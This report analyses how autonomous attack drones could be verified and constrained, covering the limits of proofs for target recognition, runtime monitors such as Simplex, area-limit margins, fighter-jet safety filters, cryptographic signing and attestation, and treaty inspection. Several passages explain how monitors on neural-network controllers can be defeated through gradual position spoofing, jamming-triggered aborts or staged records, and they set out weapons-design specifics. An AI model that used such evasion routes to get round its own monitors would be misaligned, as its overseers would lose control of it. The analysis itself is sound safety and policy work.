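The main problem is specifying what to prove, and faster tools and larger networks won't solve it. A reviewer wants to know that the network will never label an image of a civilian vehicle as a "target". To prove this, engineers would need a mathematical description of the set of all images of civilian vehicles, and no such description exists. "Surrendering" and "military vehicle" also have no definition in terms of pixels.

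A local robustness proof avoids the difficulty by showing only that the network gives the same answer for every image within a distance ε of a chosen image. That answer may be wrong. A network that labels everything a target is robust for every image and every ε. If a network mistakes an ambulance for a rocket launcher, a robustness proof for that image shows that it will make the same mistake on all images within ε of it.

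A person can supply the correct labels for test images, so developers can count only the images that the network classifies both correctly and robustly. A drone in flight has no correct label to check its answer against, so it could at best establish that the answer is stable.

Robustness can be the wrong requirement. A white flag seen from 300 meters may take up only a few pixels. If the specification requires the network to give the same answer however those pixels change, it requires the network to ignore the flag. A limit ε on pixel changes is safe only if no change within it alters what the image means, and someone has to judge that for each image.

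Some researchers use a second network to supply the missing description. In one set of competition problems, a generator produces pictures of a vehicle at a given distance, with four further numbers that control the surroundings. The verification tool then tries to prove that another network estimates the distance correctly for every picture in a small range of those settings. The winning tool solved 20 of 21 such problems, 8 of them with a proof. This property is closer to a real requirement than one about pixel changes, because it concerns vehicles and distances. But the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, so it does not cover a vehicle under a camouflage net if the generator never learned to draw one.

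A rule that allowed fielding only after a proof of correct target recognition would therefore require proving a property that nobody can yet state mathematically. If the rule instead required local robustness, which can be proved at least for small networks, a drone could comply and still attack the wrong vehicles.

### Narrower targets and other sensors

Developers could make the task easier by narrowing the class of targets, for example from "military vehicle" to one model of rocket launcher. The ICRC's proposed restriction to objects that are military by nature would also narrow the class. With a target as specific as one launcher, people would rarely disagree about the correct label, and engineers could generate images of it from a three-dimensional model, from many angles and in many kinds of light. The camera-movement problems in the competition similarly use images computed from a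 detailed scan of a room.

A narrow target class describes the target better, but the drone must also reject everything else, which is as hard to define as before. The argument holds only if the network never mistakes a civilian object for the launcher, and if the real launcher still looks like the model after its crew has covered it with branches and a tarpaulin. A narrow class probably reduces mistakes a good deal, but it doesn't prove that the drone will identify targets correctly.

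Proof is more feasible for sensors that measure a physical signature. A radar emits pulses at a certain frequency and in a certain pattern, and a weapon such as the Harpy searches for these instead of a shape. As with ACAS Xu, each input has a physical meaning, so engineers can write a rule such as "never attack unless the frequency and the interval between pulses lie within these limits". A short ordinary program can enforce this rule, and engineers can readily prove that it does with current methods. The drone could also keep its camera and attack only if both the signature and the picture match.

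This assumes that only lawful targets have the signature. A civilian radar may use a similar frequency, and the enemy can place a cheap transmitter beside a school. In 2003, the Patriot missile system's classification criteria were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado jet, and a proof that the software applied them correctly would not have saved the crew. Many targets, including a parked truck with its engine off, emit little that would distinguish them.

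### Conformal prediction

Developers can also seek a guaranteed error rate instead of a proof for each answer. Conformal prediction provides this for almost any network, whatever its size. It replaces the network's single label with a set of possible labels large enough to contain the correct one with a chosen probability.

Suppose the developers want at least a 99% chance that the labels the network returns for an image include the correct one. They take 999 labeled images not used in training and give each a score that is high when the network has little confidence in the correct label. They set the threshold at the 990th smallest score. For a new image, the network returns every label whose score is no higher than the threshold. If the new image comes from the same source as the other 999, the score of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking.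 There is therefore at least a 99% chance that this score is among the lowest 990 and that the network includes the correct label.

The drone would attack only if the set contained the target class and nothing else. It could then attack something outside that class only if the set omitted the correct label, which happens for at most 1% of images on average. Unlike a robustness proof, this guarantee is about correct answers, and it needs no definition of a civilian vehicle beyond the labels people gave the images.

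If one image in 100 shows an ambulance, the drones could mistake every ambulance for a target and still meet a guarantee that errors average no more than 1%. The developers can prevent this by setting a separate threshold for ambulances, but a useful guarantee of 99.9% for that class requires at least 999 ambulance images.

The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, meaning that the new image and the earlier ones were equally likely to arrive in any order. Snow can break this assumption if the earlier images were taken in summer. An enemy who adapts can also break it, just as they can make the results of test flights unreliable.

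Two tools in the competition use conformal methods to verify networks. One of them, NNV, uses these methods because they scale better to large networks and inputs, though the guarantee they give is only probabilistic. When a tool draws random changes to a single image, it generates the samples itself, so they are exchangeable by design, as conformal methods require. But the result then describes random changes, and an enemy with access to a captured drone would search for the most damaging change.

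The developers could recalibrate the drones' threshold with recent images from the front. Someone would have to collect those images and label them correctly, and the new threshold would be reliable only until conditions changed again.

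## Limits enforced while the weapon operates

Engineers can limit what a drone does with its recognition software's output, even though they can't yet prove that the software picks the right targets. A runtime monitor is a simple component that watches a more complex one and overrides it when the complex one is about to break a limit. In the hypothetical fleet of 10,000 drones, a monitor could turn a drone around before it leaves its permitted area, whatever its camera shows.

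### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes its parts. A primary controller, which may be too complex to verify, does the main job. A backup controller computes a simple, safe response. A monitor checks whether the system is about to break a limit, and if so, a switch gives control to the backup.

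*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the backup doesn't need the abilities of the primary controller. On the imaginary drone, the primary controller would search for vehicles and steer towards them, while the backup would only turn around and fly home. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, which runs a complex controller alongside a simpler one based on the older 747. The simpler controller keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design.

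This arrangement suits weapons whose software changes often, because the proofs of the monitor, switch and backup still hold when the recognition software is updated, as long as the new software can't interfere with those components. Hobbs and colleagues caution that a monitor should add to confidence in the primary controller, not replace that confidence.

The designers first have to choose a limit that leaves time to react. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour hasn't crashed yet, but no driver could stop it in time. The monitor therefore has to keep the car out of every state from which a crash is inevitable.

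The monitor also needs reliable sensors. If it takes the drone's position from the same receiver as the primary controller, a fault in that receiver gives both the wrong position. Common safeguards include checking that each component still sends a regular signal and that its data fall within a plausible range.

The switching rule can rely on a safe region that engineers work out in advance or on simulations the drone runs in flight. In the second design, the monitor predicts where the primary controller's next command would leave the drone, then simulates the backup controller from there. If the drone could still reach a safe state without crossing the limit, the command goes through; otherwise the backup takes over. The designers must also decide when to return control to the primary controller. A drone that has turned away from the edge of its area could resume its search, but one whose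 30 minutes have run out should not.

The fallback usually has to be verified software too. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace this requirement. The system keeps the last escape path that passed its check and follows that path if the backup controller fails to find a new one. In one of the paper's case studies, this prevented collisions in groups of F-16s, even though the neural networks steering them sometimes gave unsafe commands.

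A civil standard already covers such designs. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), or F3269, lets developers use a monitor instead of assuring a complex function during design. The standards organization wrote the first version in 2017 for unmanned aircraft. According to the scope reproduced by AI Standards Hub, an online catalog, the monitoring components must meet the assurance level set by a safety assessment. That level should be high if a monitor is all that prevents a fatal accident.

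F3269 also allows several monitors with different fallbacks, and the fallbacks can conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted area. A system that handles the most urgent danger first might avoid the ground by flying across the boundary. An integrated system could look for a maneuver that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

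### Working out the area limit

Suppose one of the invented drones is flying straight at the edge of its area. It must start braking while its measured distance d from the edge is still large enough:

d ≥ vτ + v²/(2a) + e.

Here v is the drone's speed towards the edge, τ is the delay before it starts to brake, a is its braking deceleration and e is the largest error in its measured position. At 30 meters per second with a delay of half a second, the drone covers 15 meters before it slows down. Braking at 5 meters per second squared takes six seconds at an average speed of 15 meters per second, which adds 90 meters. With a position error of 20 meters, d is 125 meters.

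| Case | Delay | Braking | Position error | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s | 15 m | 90 m | 20 m | 125 m |
| Half the speed | 7.5 m | 22.5 m | 20 m | 50 m |
| 10 m/s tailwind, so 40 m/s over the ground | 20 m | 160 m | 20 m | 200 m |
| Weaker braking, 3 m/s² | 15 m | 150 m | 20 m | 185 m |
| Poor navigation | 15 m | 90 m | 300 m | 405 m |

The margin has little effect in a large area. A drone at full speed can fly in any direction over 77% of a square 2 kilometers across, but over only 25% of a square 500 meters across, so a small area requires slow drones.

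The formula assumes that the drone can stop in the air, as a quadcopter can. A fixed-wing drone has to turn instead, and the radius of a level turn is v²/(g tan φ), where g is gravity and φ is the bank angle. At 30 meters per second and a bank of 45 degrees, the radius is 92 meters, so the total is about the same as before. At a bank of 30 degrees, the radius is 159 meters and the total rises to 194 meters, not counting the distance the drone covers while rolling into the turn. A wind of 10 meters per second towards the edge would carry the drone another 48 meters during a quarter turn at 45 degrees, and the drone would keep drifting towards the edge until it had turned further.

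False position signals are a bigger problem because no fixed margin covers them. A monitor can reject a sudden jump of 500 meters, since the drone can't fly that far in a second. But an enemy who shifts the signal by one meter per second produces the same error in a little over eight minutes, and each step looks plausible. A second source that is accurate enough, such as motion sensors or a comparison of camera images with a map, can expose the difference. If the enemy jams the signal instead, the drone can increase e as its position becomes less certain. Once the required distance exceeds its distance from the edge, it has to abort.

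The warhead can also cause harm outside the area the drone is confined to. If fragments can kill at 50 meters, the monitor would have to forbid attacks on anything within 50 meters of the area's edge, plus a margin for misses.

### Collision avoidance on fighters

The best operational evidence for such monitors comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16s in 2014. The system repeatedly predicts the path of an escape maneuver and compares it with a terrain map. If the path comes within a safety buffer of the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. In May 2016 it saved a student pilot who had passed out in a turn and whose aircraft had dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds.

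Auto GCAS has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, according to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated summary by the Air Force Research Laboratory. The laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98% of deaths from F-16s flying into the ground. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) cites a forecast that the system would save 11 F-16s and nine pilots over the fleet's remaining life, so it appears to have reached that forecast early.

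Air Combat Command, which oversees the Air Force's combat aircraft, reports that tests before fielding included 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure. If the pull-ups were independent trials, the zero-failure bound would rule out failure rates above about 1 in 560. Pull-ups on the same flight share an aircraft and a map, so the evidence is somewhat weaker.

The developers' hardest problem was unnecessary activations, which pilots call nuisances. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) interviewed 15 test pilots for *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* and found that avoiding false alarms did most to earn their trust. To find an acceptable threshold, the developers had pilots fly at terrain, pull up when they became uncomfortable and then rate their anxiety. The developers concluded from these flights that an automatic pull-up isn't a nuisance if it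 starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

The Air Force doesn't appear to have published how often the system activates unnecessarily in service. One pilot quoted by Hobbs and colleagues thought that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who trust the system too much may fly more aggressively. Commanders might similarly plan attacks closer to a village because they trust the area limit.

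Auto GCAS shows that a simple monitor can work for years on hundreds of combat aircraft. But the ground doesn't move or deceive the aircraft, and a pilot is on board. Because of the pilot, the developers ranked doing no harm and not interfering above preventing collisions, and they made the system inactive when a component it depends on fails. On an unsupervised drone, a monitor that switched itself off would leave the unverified software in control, so a monitor failure would have to trigger an abort.

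### Tests on the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a modified F-16 that software can fly. In a DARPA program, a learned agent flew it on several sorties against simulated adversaries, according to *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024). Public accounts of safety limits on the aircraft come mostly from other experiments.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyzes the hazards of a proposed flight test in which a neural network would keep an aircraft in formation. A monitor would prevent collisions, but the test would also have a safety pilot ready to take control and extra spacing to give the pilot time to react. Engineers would simulate every scenario first. The analysis covers only the test, which needs less than an operational system would. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with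 Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a neural network flew a simulated X-62A while a safety filter kept it inside a boundary and away from other aircraft.

The most detailed results from real flights come from Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*. In September 2024, they tested a safety filter on the X-62A, with a human pilot trying to break the limits. Instead of switching all at once, as Simplex does, the filter blends two commands:

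command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback command.

The weight λ is close to 0 when the aircraft is well within its limits and rises smoothly to 1 at the edge of the safe region. The fallback was a level 180-degree turn. The filter had to keep the aircraft inside a boundary, at an altitude between 18,700 and 22,700 feet, and at a load between 0.2 and 4 g. Tests applied these limits separately and in combination.

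Singletary and colleagues count all 14 tests as successes. The aircraft never crossed the boundary or the altitude limits, but it did exceed the force limits by fractions of a g, because its controls responded in a more complicated way than they did in the model. The model also left out wind. Near the altitude limits, the aircraft bobbed up and down as the pilot and the filter worked against each other. Even 14 trials without a violation would rule out only failure rates above about 19%, so most of the confidence in the filter has to come from the mathematics and the model. Singletary runs a company that develops such safety systems.

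Singletary and colleagues also describe earlier outdoor tests in which a quadcopter flying at over 100 kilometers per hour stopped before a boundary. The invented drone flies at a similar speed, 108 kilometers per hour, so its area limit is technically realistic.

War is harder than these tests. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A tests didn't involve real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative adversaries or missions other than air-to-air combat. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent had flown another modified F-16, with a pilot on board who could retake control with a switch. The program is meant to lead to teams of uncrewed aircraft, but the announcement gives no results for safety limits. There appear to be no public results for a verified monitor on an armed drone, or on the uncrewed jets the Air Force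 wants to fly alongside its fighters.

### Which limits a monitor can enforce

A monitor can enforce a limit if the weapon can measure the relevant quantity without relying on the software that the monitor supervises.

| Limit | What the monitor needs | Enforceable? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Position and speed | Yes | False position signals |
| Time | A clock that survives restarts | Yes | An attack may begin just before the limit and end after it |
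| Altitude | Air pressure or a radar altimeter | Yes | Air pressure doesn't give the height above a hill |
| Number of attacks | A counter | Yes, for each drone | A limit for the whole fleet needs communication |
| Loss of link | Time since the last valid message | Yes, if there is a link | The enemy can trigger it by jamming |
| Target identity | A reliable description of the target | Mostly no | The monitor would need recognition software of its own |
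| Proportionality | The expected civilian harm and military advantage | No | The military advantage isn't measurable |

Limiting how many attacks each weapon can make is different from limiting how many a fleet can make. Each of the hypothetical drones can attack only once, because it destroys itself, but 10,000 drones can make 10,000 attacks. If a commander wants no more than 20 attacks in an area and the drones don't communicate, the only sure way to enforce that limit is to launch no more than 20 drones.

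Requiring a weapon to return when it loses contact is useful if the weapon has an operator and can authenticate messages. The hypothetical drones have no link after launch, so this rule would ground them. Militaries often want autonomy so that weapons can keep operating when the enemy jams their radio links, and a drone that returns whenever it loses contact cannot do that.

A monitor could partly check a target's identity by requiring a certain temperature or radar signal, or by requiring two recognition programs to agree. These checks may prevent many mistakes, but a delivery van with a hot engine can pass the temperature check, and both programs may misread the same image. A rule that the drone may attack only when its software is at least 95% confident is easy to enforce, but the confidence figure comes from the software that the monitor is supposed to check.

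Planners can turn some legal duties into limits on where the weapon may attack. They can load the coordinates of known hospitals and schools and have the monitor block attacks within, say, 300 meters of them. This protects buildings that are mapped accurately, but not an ambulance on the road or a school that moved into a cellar last week.

### Why stopping a weapon can be dangerous

A monitor is useful only if the fallback is safer than carrying on. Hobbs and colleagues give typical safe states for vehicles, such as coming to rest for a car or quadcopter and circling for a fixed-wing aircraft. The 777's simpler controller keeps the airliner flying, which is the safe outcome for the people on board. A circling weapon still carries explosives and will run out of power, and in the invented fleet no operator can take over while it circles.

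The drone could fly home. If the launch site is 15 kilometers away, the flight takes more than eight minutes at 30 meters per second, so the monitor has to end the search while the battery still has enough charge for the return. The drone would also arrive over friendly troops with a live warhead, and the enemy might follow it to the launch crew.

A drone that finds no target could land where it is. Suppose 5,000 of 10,000 drones do this, and the mechanism that disarms the warhead fails on 2% of them. That leaves 100 live munitions on the ground for farmers, children or advancing soldiers to find. The enemy could also recover the intact drones and study their software for weaknesses. Self-destruction in the air avoids both problems, but over a town the fragments may kill people. A warhead that stays unarmed until the final dive would make most aborts before that point safer.

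Stopping during the dive is harder. Given the delay and braking figures used for the area limit, a drone diving at 30 meters per second needs 105 meters to stop, so it cannot stop in the last 3.5 seconds before impact. It could still swerve by about 20 meters, but would then hit a spot that no software had checked.

An abort can also get people killed on the side that launched the weapon. If infantry are counting on drones to stop an armored column, and jamming makes every monitor abort at once, the infantry face the column alone. This is also a common-cause failure, even though each monitor works as designed. An enemy who discovers the rule can trigger the aborts on purpose. The US directive requires a weapon that can't keep to its time and area limits to stop or ask an operator, but if a ship's gun holds fire while missiles approach, the ship may be lost.

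The acceptable rate of false aborts therefore depends on the weapon. If the monitor wrongly stops one attack drone in 100, the fleet loses 100 of 10,000 attacks, and the military can launch more $3,000 drones. If a ship's gun faces 20 missiles and its monitor has a 1% chance of wrongly blocking each engagement, there is an 18% chance that at least one missile gets past the gun without being fired on. Strict limits are much easier to justify for cheap attack drones than for weapons that protect a crew.

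## Cryptographic checks on commands, software and records

A runtime monitor offers no protection if someone has replaced it or if an unauthorized person has loaded the operating area it enforces. Proofs and test results apply to a design, but the launch crew has to decide whether to launch a particular drone. Cryptographic checks can link that drone to the verified design and link an order to the person who gave it.

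### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string called a hash, typically 64 characters long. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same hash. An engineer can therefore check whether two copies of the hypothetical drone's software, including the 20 million numbers in its recognition network, are identical by comparing their 64-character hashes.

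A hash alone doesn't show who made the file, because an intruder who swaps the file can swap the hash too. A digital signature solves this with a pair of linked keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign the hash. Others can use the public key to check the signature but not to create one.

One common method, RSA, works like this with very small numbers. The public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. To sign a file whose hash is 4, the signer raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. To check it, the drone raises 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the hash. If someone has altered the file so that its hash is 5, the remainder is still 4, so the two don't match and the drone rejects the file. Anyone who notices that 33 is 3 × 11 can work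 out the private key, so real keys use numbers of more than 600 digits that nobody knows how to factor.

### From the factory to the launcher

Suppose officials have approved version 14 of the fleet's software. One of them signs it with a private key that never leaves a guarded building. The factory installs the software and stores the matching public key in a part of the processor that nobody can rewrite.

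Whenever the drone powers up, a small program in that permanent memory checks the signature on the next program before starting it. That program checks the one after it, and so on until the whole system is running. This procedure, called secure boot, guarantees that the drone starts only software signed with the private key. The military has to trust the processor, the permanent program and the people who guard the key, because anyone who stole it could sign software for all 10,000 drones. It also has to trust the approved software to resist attacks in flight, since the check happens only at start-up. An old version with a known fault still has a valid signature, so the drone should also refuse any version older than the newest one it has run.

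The launch crew needs its own evidence of which software the drone is running. It gets this through attestation, in which the drone sends a signed report of its software. The crew's tablet sends the drone a random number. A security chip in the drone combines this number with the hashes it recorded during start-up, signs the result with a key unique to that drone and sends it back. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old report. If the hashes match version 14, the crew knows that the chip recorded version 14 when the drone last started. The crew still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and trust that nobody has extracted the key. The hashes must also cover the recognition network, or someone could replace the network without changing the report.

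The commander signs a mission file containing the corners of the area, the permitted times, the target class, the software version and the drones' serial numbers. The drone checks the signature before it arms, and this check is the "valid authorization" in the proof about weapon release. It guarantees that someone with the commander's key approved exactly these limits and that nobody has changed them since. The limits can still be wrong, because a file with two digits of a coordinate swapped can have a valid signature. The drone must also permanently record that it has used the file, or it could accept the same authorization again after a reboot.

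In flight, the drone keeps a log in which each hash covers the new entry and the previous hash:

hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁, entryₖ).

Changing the entry for minute 12 changes every later hash. If someone outside the unit holds the last hash, anyone can detect the change by recalculating the chain. This makes the log tamper-evident, although the unit can still destroy it. The chain also can't show that an entry was true when the drone wrote it. If the enemy feeds the drone's receiver false signals, the log records the wrong position.

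Without a radio link, each drone in the hypothetical fleet that attacks destroys its log along with itself, so the military would mostly recover logs from drones that returned without attacking.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A drone can pass every check in this chain and still attack a tractor, because the signature on version 14 shows only that an official approved it. If that version contains the timer fault, secure boot will still start it, and will reject a repaired version until someone signs it.

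Cryptographic checks make other evidence more useful. If testers flew 2,995 clean sorties with version 14 of the software, and attestation shows that drone 7,312 runs version 14, the results apply to that drone's software. Without attestation, a reviewer has to assume that nobody changed the software between testing and launch. Hashes would also make it harder to hide an update. A retrained recognition network has a new hash even if its developer calls the retraining routine maintenance, though officials must still decide whether the change is substantial.

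### The locks on nuclear weapons

The United States has used codes to control weapons since the 1960s. A permissive action link is a device that prevents anyone from arming or launching a nuclear weapon without the right code, according to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*. President Kennedy ordered these devices for all nuclear weapons under NATO commands in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962).

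An attached memo by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, lists four possible aims in order of difficulty:

1. Stop a single psychotic individual from using a weapon.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements of US control.
3. Prevent American or allied forces from using weapons without authorization in a crisis or in combat.
4. Make a stolen weapon unusable.

Wiesner thought the available locks would probably achieve the first aim and would deter unauthorized use by troops. The fourth aim would require more research, for example on weapons that destroy themselves when someone tries to bypass the lock. Bellovin (2004), a computer scientist who has studied the locks, says the original motive for them was control over allies.

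Wiesner estimated that the program Kennedy chose would cost $23.4 million and that installation would be complete by August 1964. It took much longer, partly because the military resisted. In 1974 the secretary of defense learned that many tactical nuclear weapons still had no coded locks, and fitting the locks took about two more years. Later designs placed the lock deep inside the weapon and disabled the weapon after too many wrong codes.

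The protection a lock gives depends on how officials handle its codes, which the White House memo describes as a "communication and management problem". They could keep the code at a high headquarters or, if circumstances demanded, release it to the American custodian in the field. Once the custodian had the code, the weapon would be as ready for use as it was before it had a lock, and under no tighter control.

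The link also controls only whether someone can arm the weapon. An article in War on the Rocks describes its purpose as keeping warheads safe during transit and storage. Once an authorized crew has entered the code, the link does not affect where the bomb falls. Much of the danger from an autonomous drone arises later, while it searches for a target.

Nuclear weapons are also few and heavily guarded. The Department of Defense requires at least two cleared and trained people to be present whenever anyone has access to one. It screens these people for reliability and keeps armed forces ready to retake a lost weapon. Feaver and Geers write in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* that leaders wanted civilian control of nuclear weapons "far in excess" of what conventional weapons required. No military will guard 10,000 drones at $3,000 each in this way. The US directive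 requires protection against tampering in proportion to the possible harm.

The closest nuclear equivalent to a small drone was probably the Davy Crockett, a small missile meant for use near the front. Wiesner's program included no specific lock for it because its size and possible forward deployment made it particularly difficult to lock. The electronics for a lock are now small and cheap enough for a drone, but soldiers still have to get codes or signed orders to the front and keep the enemy from capturing the equipment.

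Drones have one advantage over the early nuclear locks, which could check a code only if they contained it or something equivalent. A drone that checks signatures holds only a public key, so an enemy who takes it apart doesn't learn how to sign orders. Bellovin mentions a claim that Kennedy's order led the National Security Agency to invent public-key cryptography.

### Keys for ten thousand drones

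With digital signatures, all the drones can carry the same public key from headquarters. Headquarters signs a certificate for each commander's key, which limits that commander to certain areas and dates. When a new commander takes over, headquarters issues a new certificate, and nobody has to reprogram the drones. If each drone had its own unlock code instead, launch crews would have to match 10,000 codes to 10,000 drones, and mixing up 1% of them would keep 100 drones on the ground.

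The enemy will capture some drones intact. If all 10,000 drones share a secret key, one captured drone can compromise the whole fleet. If each has its own attestation key, the enemy can use a captured key to impersonate only that drone. The enemy can still study the captured drone's software for weaknesses that the other drones share.

Losing a commander's signing device is worse, because an enemy who also has some of the drones could give them valid orders to attack their former owners. Headquarters can revoke the certificate, but a drone in a crate or in flight without a radio link won't receive the revocation. Certificates that expire after a day would limit the damage, but a brigade cut off from headquarters for two days would then lose the use of its drones, perhaps when it needed them most. Expiry also requires a trustworthy clock, because a drone that takes the time from false satellite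 signals may accept orders signed with an expired certificate.

Nuclear planners faced the same conflict between control and availability. Between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations, up to seven senior commanders had advance authority to use nuclear weapons, according to Feaver and Geers. The authority was for cases when nobody could reach the president, so a code that only Washington held would have defeated its purpose. The commanders had to have everything needed to give an order that looked legitimate, and civilians had to rely on the commanders' integrity. With small drones, many more people at much lower ranks would hold comparable authority.

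If a weapon has a communications link, its designers must also decide what happens when a lost link returns. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute that a weapon should lose permissions as soon as the evidence behind them fails and regain them slowly. If one good signal restored full permission, an enemy could time its jamming to control when the weapon may attack. Oktenli also wants each permission to lapse when the software version changes. For example, a mission file signed for version 14 would stop working once the crew installed version 15, and the commander would have to sign a new one.

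### Records that a person ordered the attack

Similar tools might help with treaty verification if states agreed to ban autonomous weapons. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) propose checking after an attack whether a person ordered it. They wrote the paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics that campaigns for limits on such weapons. They concede that it is "virtually impossible" to verify that software has no autonomous mode, and that states would consider inspecting the software far too intrusive. Making a semi-autonomous weapon fully autonomous could be as easy as changing a setting in its software.

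In Gubrud and Altmann's scheme, the operator's console records what the operator saw, the commands, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. The operator and the commander may also carry physical keys that identify them and are needed to operate the weapon. When the operator orders an attack, a device on the console calculates a hash of the record and stores it with the time. Gubrud and Altmann call this device a "glass box" because its hardware and software are open to inspection. The console sends the hash and time to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately records when the weapon fires. The state keeps the full record, and inspectors periodically collect only the hashes and times, which reveal nothing useful about the attack.

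Suppose inspectors later ask about an attack at 11:52. The state gives them the record, and they calculate its hash. If the hash matches the one they already hold, nobody has altered the record since the attack. The order's timestamp must also be earlier than the firing's. If the weapon's glass box contains the console's hash, the weapon and console were in contact around the time of the attack.

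Altmann (2024) argues in *Verification Is Possible* that this would make compliance with a ban checkable "with an adequate degree of certainty". He points out that armed forces already record attacks by remotely controlled weapons, and that the additions would cost little compared with the weapons. Inspectors could pick attacks at random or follow up suspicions, such as a reaction that seemed too fast for a person or a swarm that split into more groups than the available operators could have controlled. They would request the records months later, when the information no longer mattered to the fighting.

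That delay only partly solves the problem of secrecy. A year-old video can still reveal how well a sensor works at night or how a unit chooses its targets. Altmann says it is unknown whether states will agree to release original records at all. Gubrud and Altmann would let a state reveal only selected details, but inspectors might then wonder about the details it withheld.

Hidden modes remain a problem because a matching hash shows only that the record hasn't changed. A state could stage the recording, with an operator's hands on the controls while software gives the commands. It could also keep unregistered drones without glass boxes, which would leave no record to check. Even a genuine record may reveal little about human judgment if the operator approves 200 targets after two seconds on each.

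Inspectors would also need regular access to the glass boxes, which the inspected state would keep between inspections. Altmann warns that a state could load autonomous software soon after an inspection. Attestation might reveal this, but the inspectors would have to trust a security chip that the state had installed and might have made. The state, in turn, would want reassurance that a foreign inspection body's device didn't transmit its drones' locations.

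The scheme suits cheap drones least. Altmann suggests that a weapon that destroys itself should send its data to the control station before the attack, which requires a working link. His claim about cost is plausible for large armed aircraft but less so for $3,000 drones, if inspectors have to register them and check their glass boxes. The hypothetical fleet couldn't pass, because Gubrud and Altmann require a human decision for each target and no person chooses the fleet's individual targets. A hash of the signed mission file could show only that a commander had set the area and target class before launch.

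According to Altmann, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence considered arms control for AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable" but recommended looking for ways to change that. He writes that the scheme still needs development and testing, and that researchers should systematically study how states might cheat.

### Proving which model ran

Attestation shows which software a drone started. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced a particular answer from a particular input. A state could use one to convince an ally or an inspector of this without handing over its recognition software.

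Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain how these proofs work in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. The prover first publishes a commitment to the model, a hash-like fingerprint that ties the prover to one set of numbers. It then translates the model's calculations into equations in whole-number arithmetic. A neural network mostly multiplies and adds, so many of these equations are long sums. A method called sumcheck checks a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n rounds, or about 20 rounds for a million terms. In each round, the verifier sends a random number and the prover must give a consistent answer. A prover who cheats is almost certain to be caught. The verifier does little computation, but the prover must process every intermediate value in the network.

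The table gives some measured resource requirements from Xia and colleagues, from *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) and from *Certified but Private* (2026). The tests ran on different machines, so the times aren't directly comparable.

| What the proof establishes | Model | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Result of an image classifier | ResNet-101, 42.5 million trained numbers | 262 seconds |
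| Result of a small language model | GPT-2 | 21.8 seconds |
| One pass through a large language model | 13 billion trained numbers | 803 seconds |
| One step of further training | 3–13 billion trained numbers | 122–249 seconds |
| A mathematically certified property | Two or three layers of 20 neurons | 23–106 seconds |

The image classifier is the closest to the drone's recognition software, though it has about twice as many parameters. At 262 seconds per image, proving the results for all 54,000 images from a 30-minute flight would take 164 days. A proof for only the last image before an attack would occupy about a gigabyte and still take more than four minutes, so the attack would destroy the drone before the proof was finished.

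Zero-knowledge proofs look more useful before fielding. An inspector could choose 1,000 test images, and the developer could take about three days on one machine to prove how a secret model classified them. The survey describes schemes for proving a model's accuracy this way. The result would have the usual limits of a test, but the inspector would know that the developer hadn't swapped in a better model for the test.

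The work in the last row of the table combines two kinds of proof. The researchers used a verification tool to certify a property of a network that reads handwritten digits, then proved in zero knowledge that the certification was correct. For the smallest network, certification took about a tenth of a millisecond and the zero-knowledge proof took about 23 seconds. The method keeps the network secret, but someone still has to find a property worth proving.

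Proofs are getting faster to generate. One company reports generating them for a language model with 31 billion parameters at 53 tokens (pieces of words) per second, which would be far faster than anything in the table. According to Xia and colleagues, this figure comes from the vendor's blog and has not been peer reviewed.

Other methods need less computation but give weaker guarantees. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the prover commits to all the intermediate values of a run, then reveals only those along a path through the network. For a language model with seven billion parameters, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zero-knowledge proof. The verifier checks only a sample of the values, so a single check could miss a change outside that sample.

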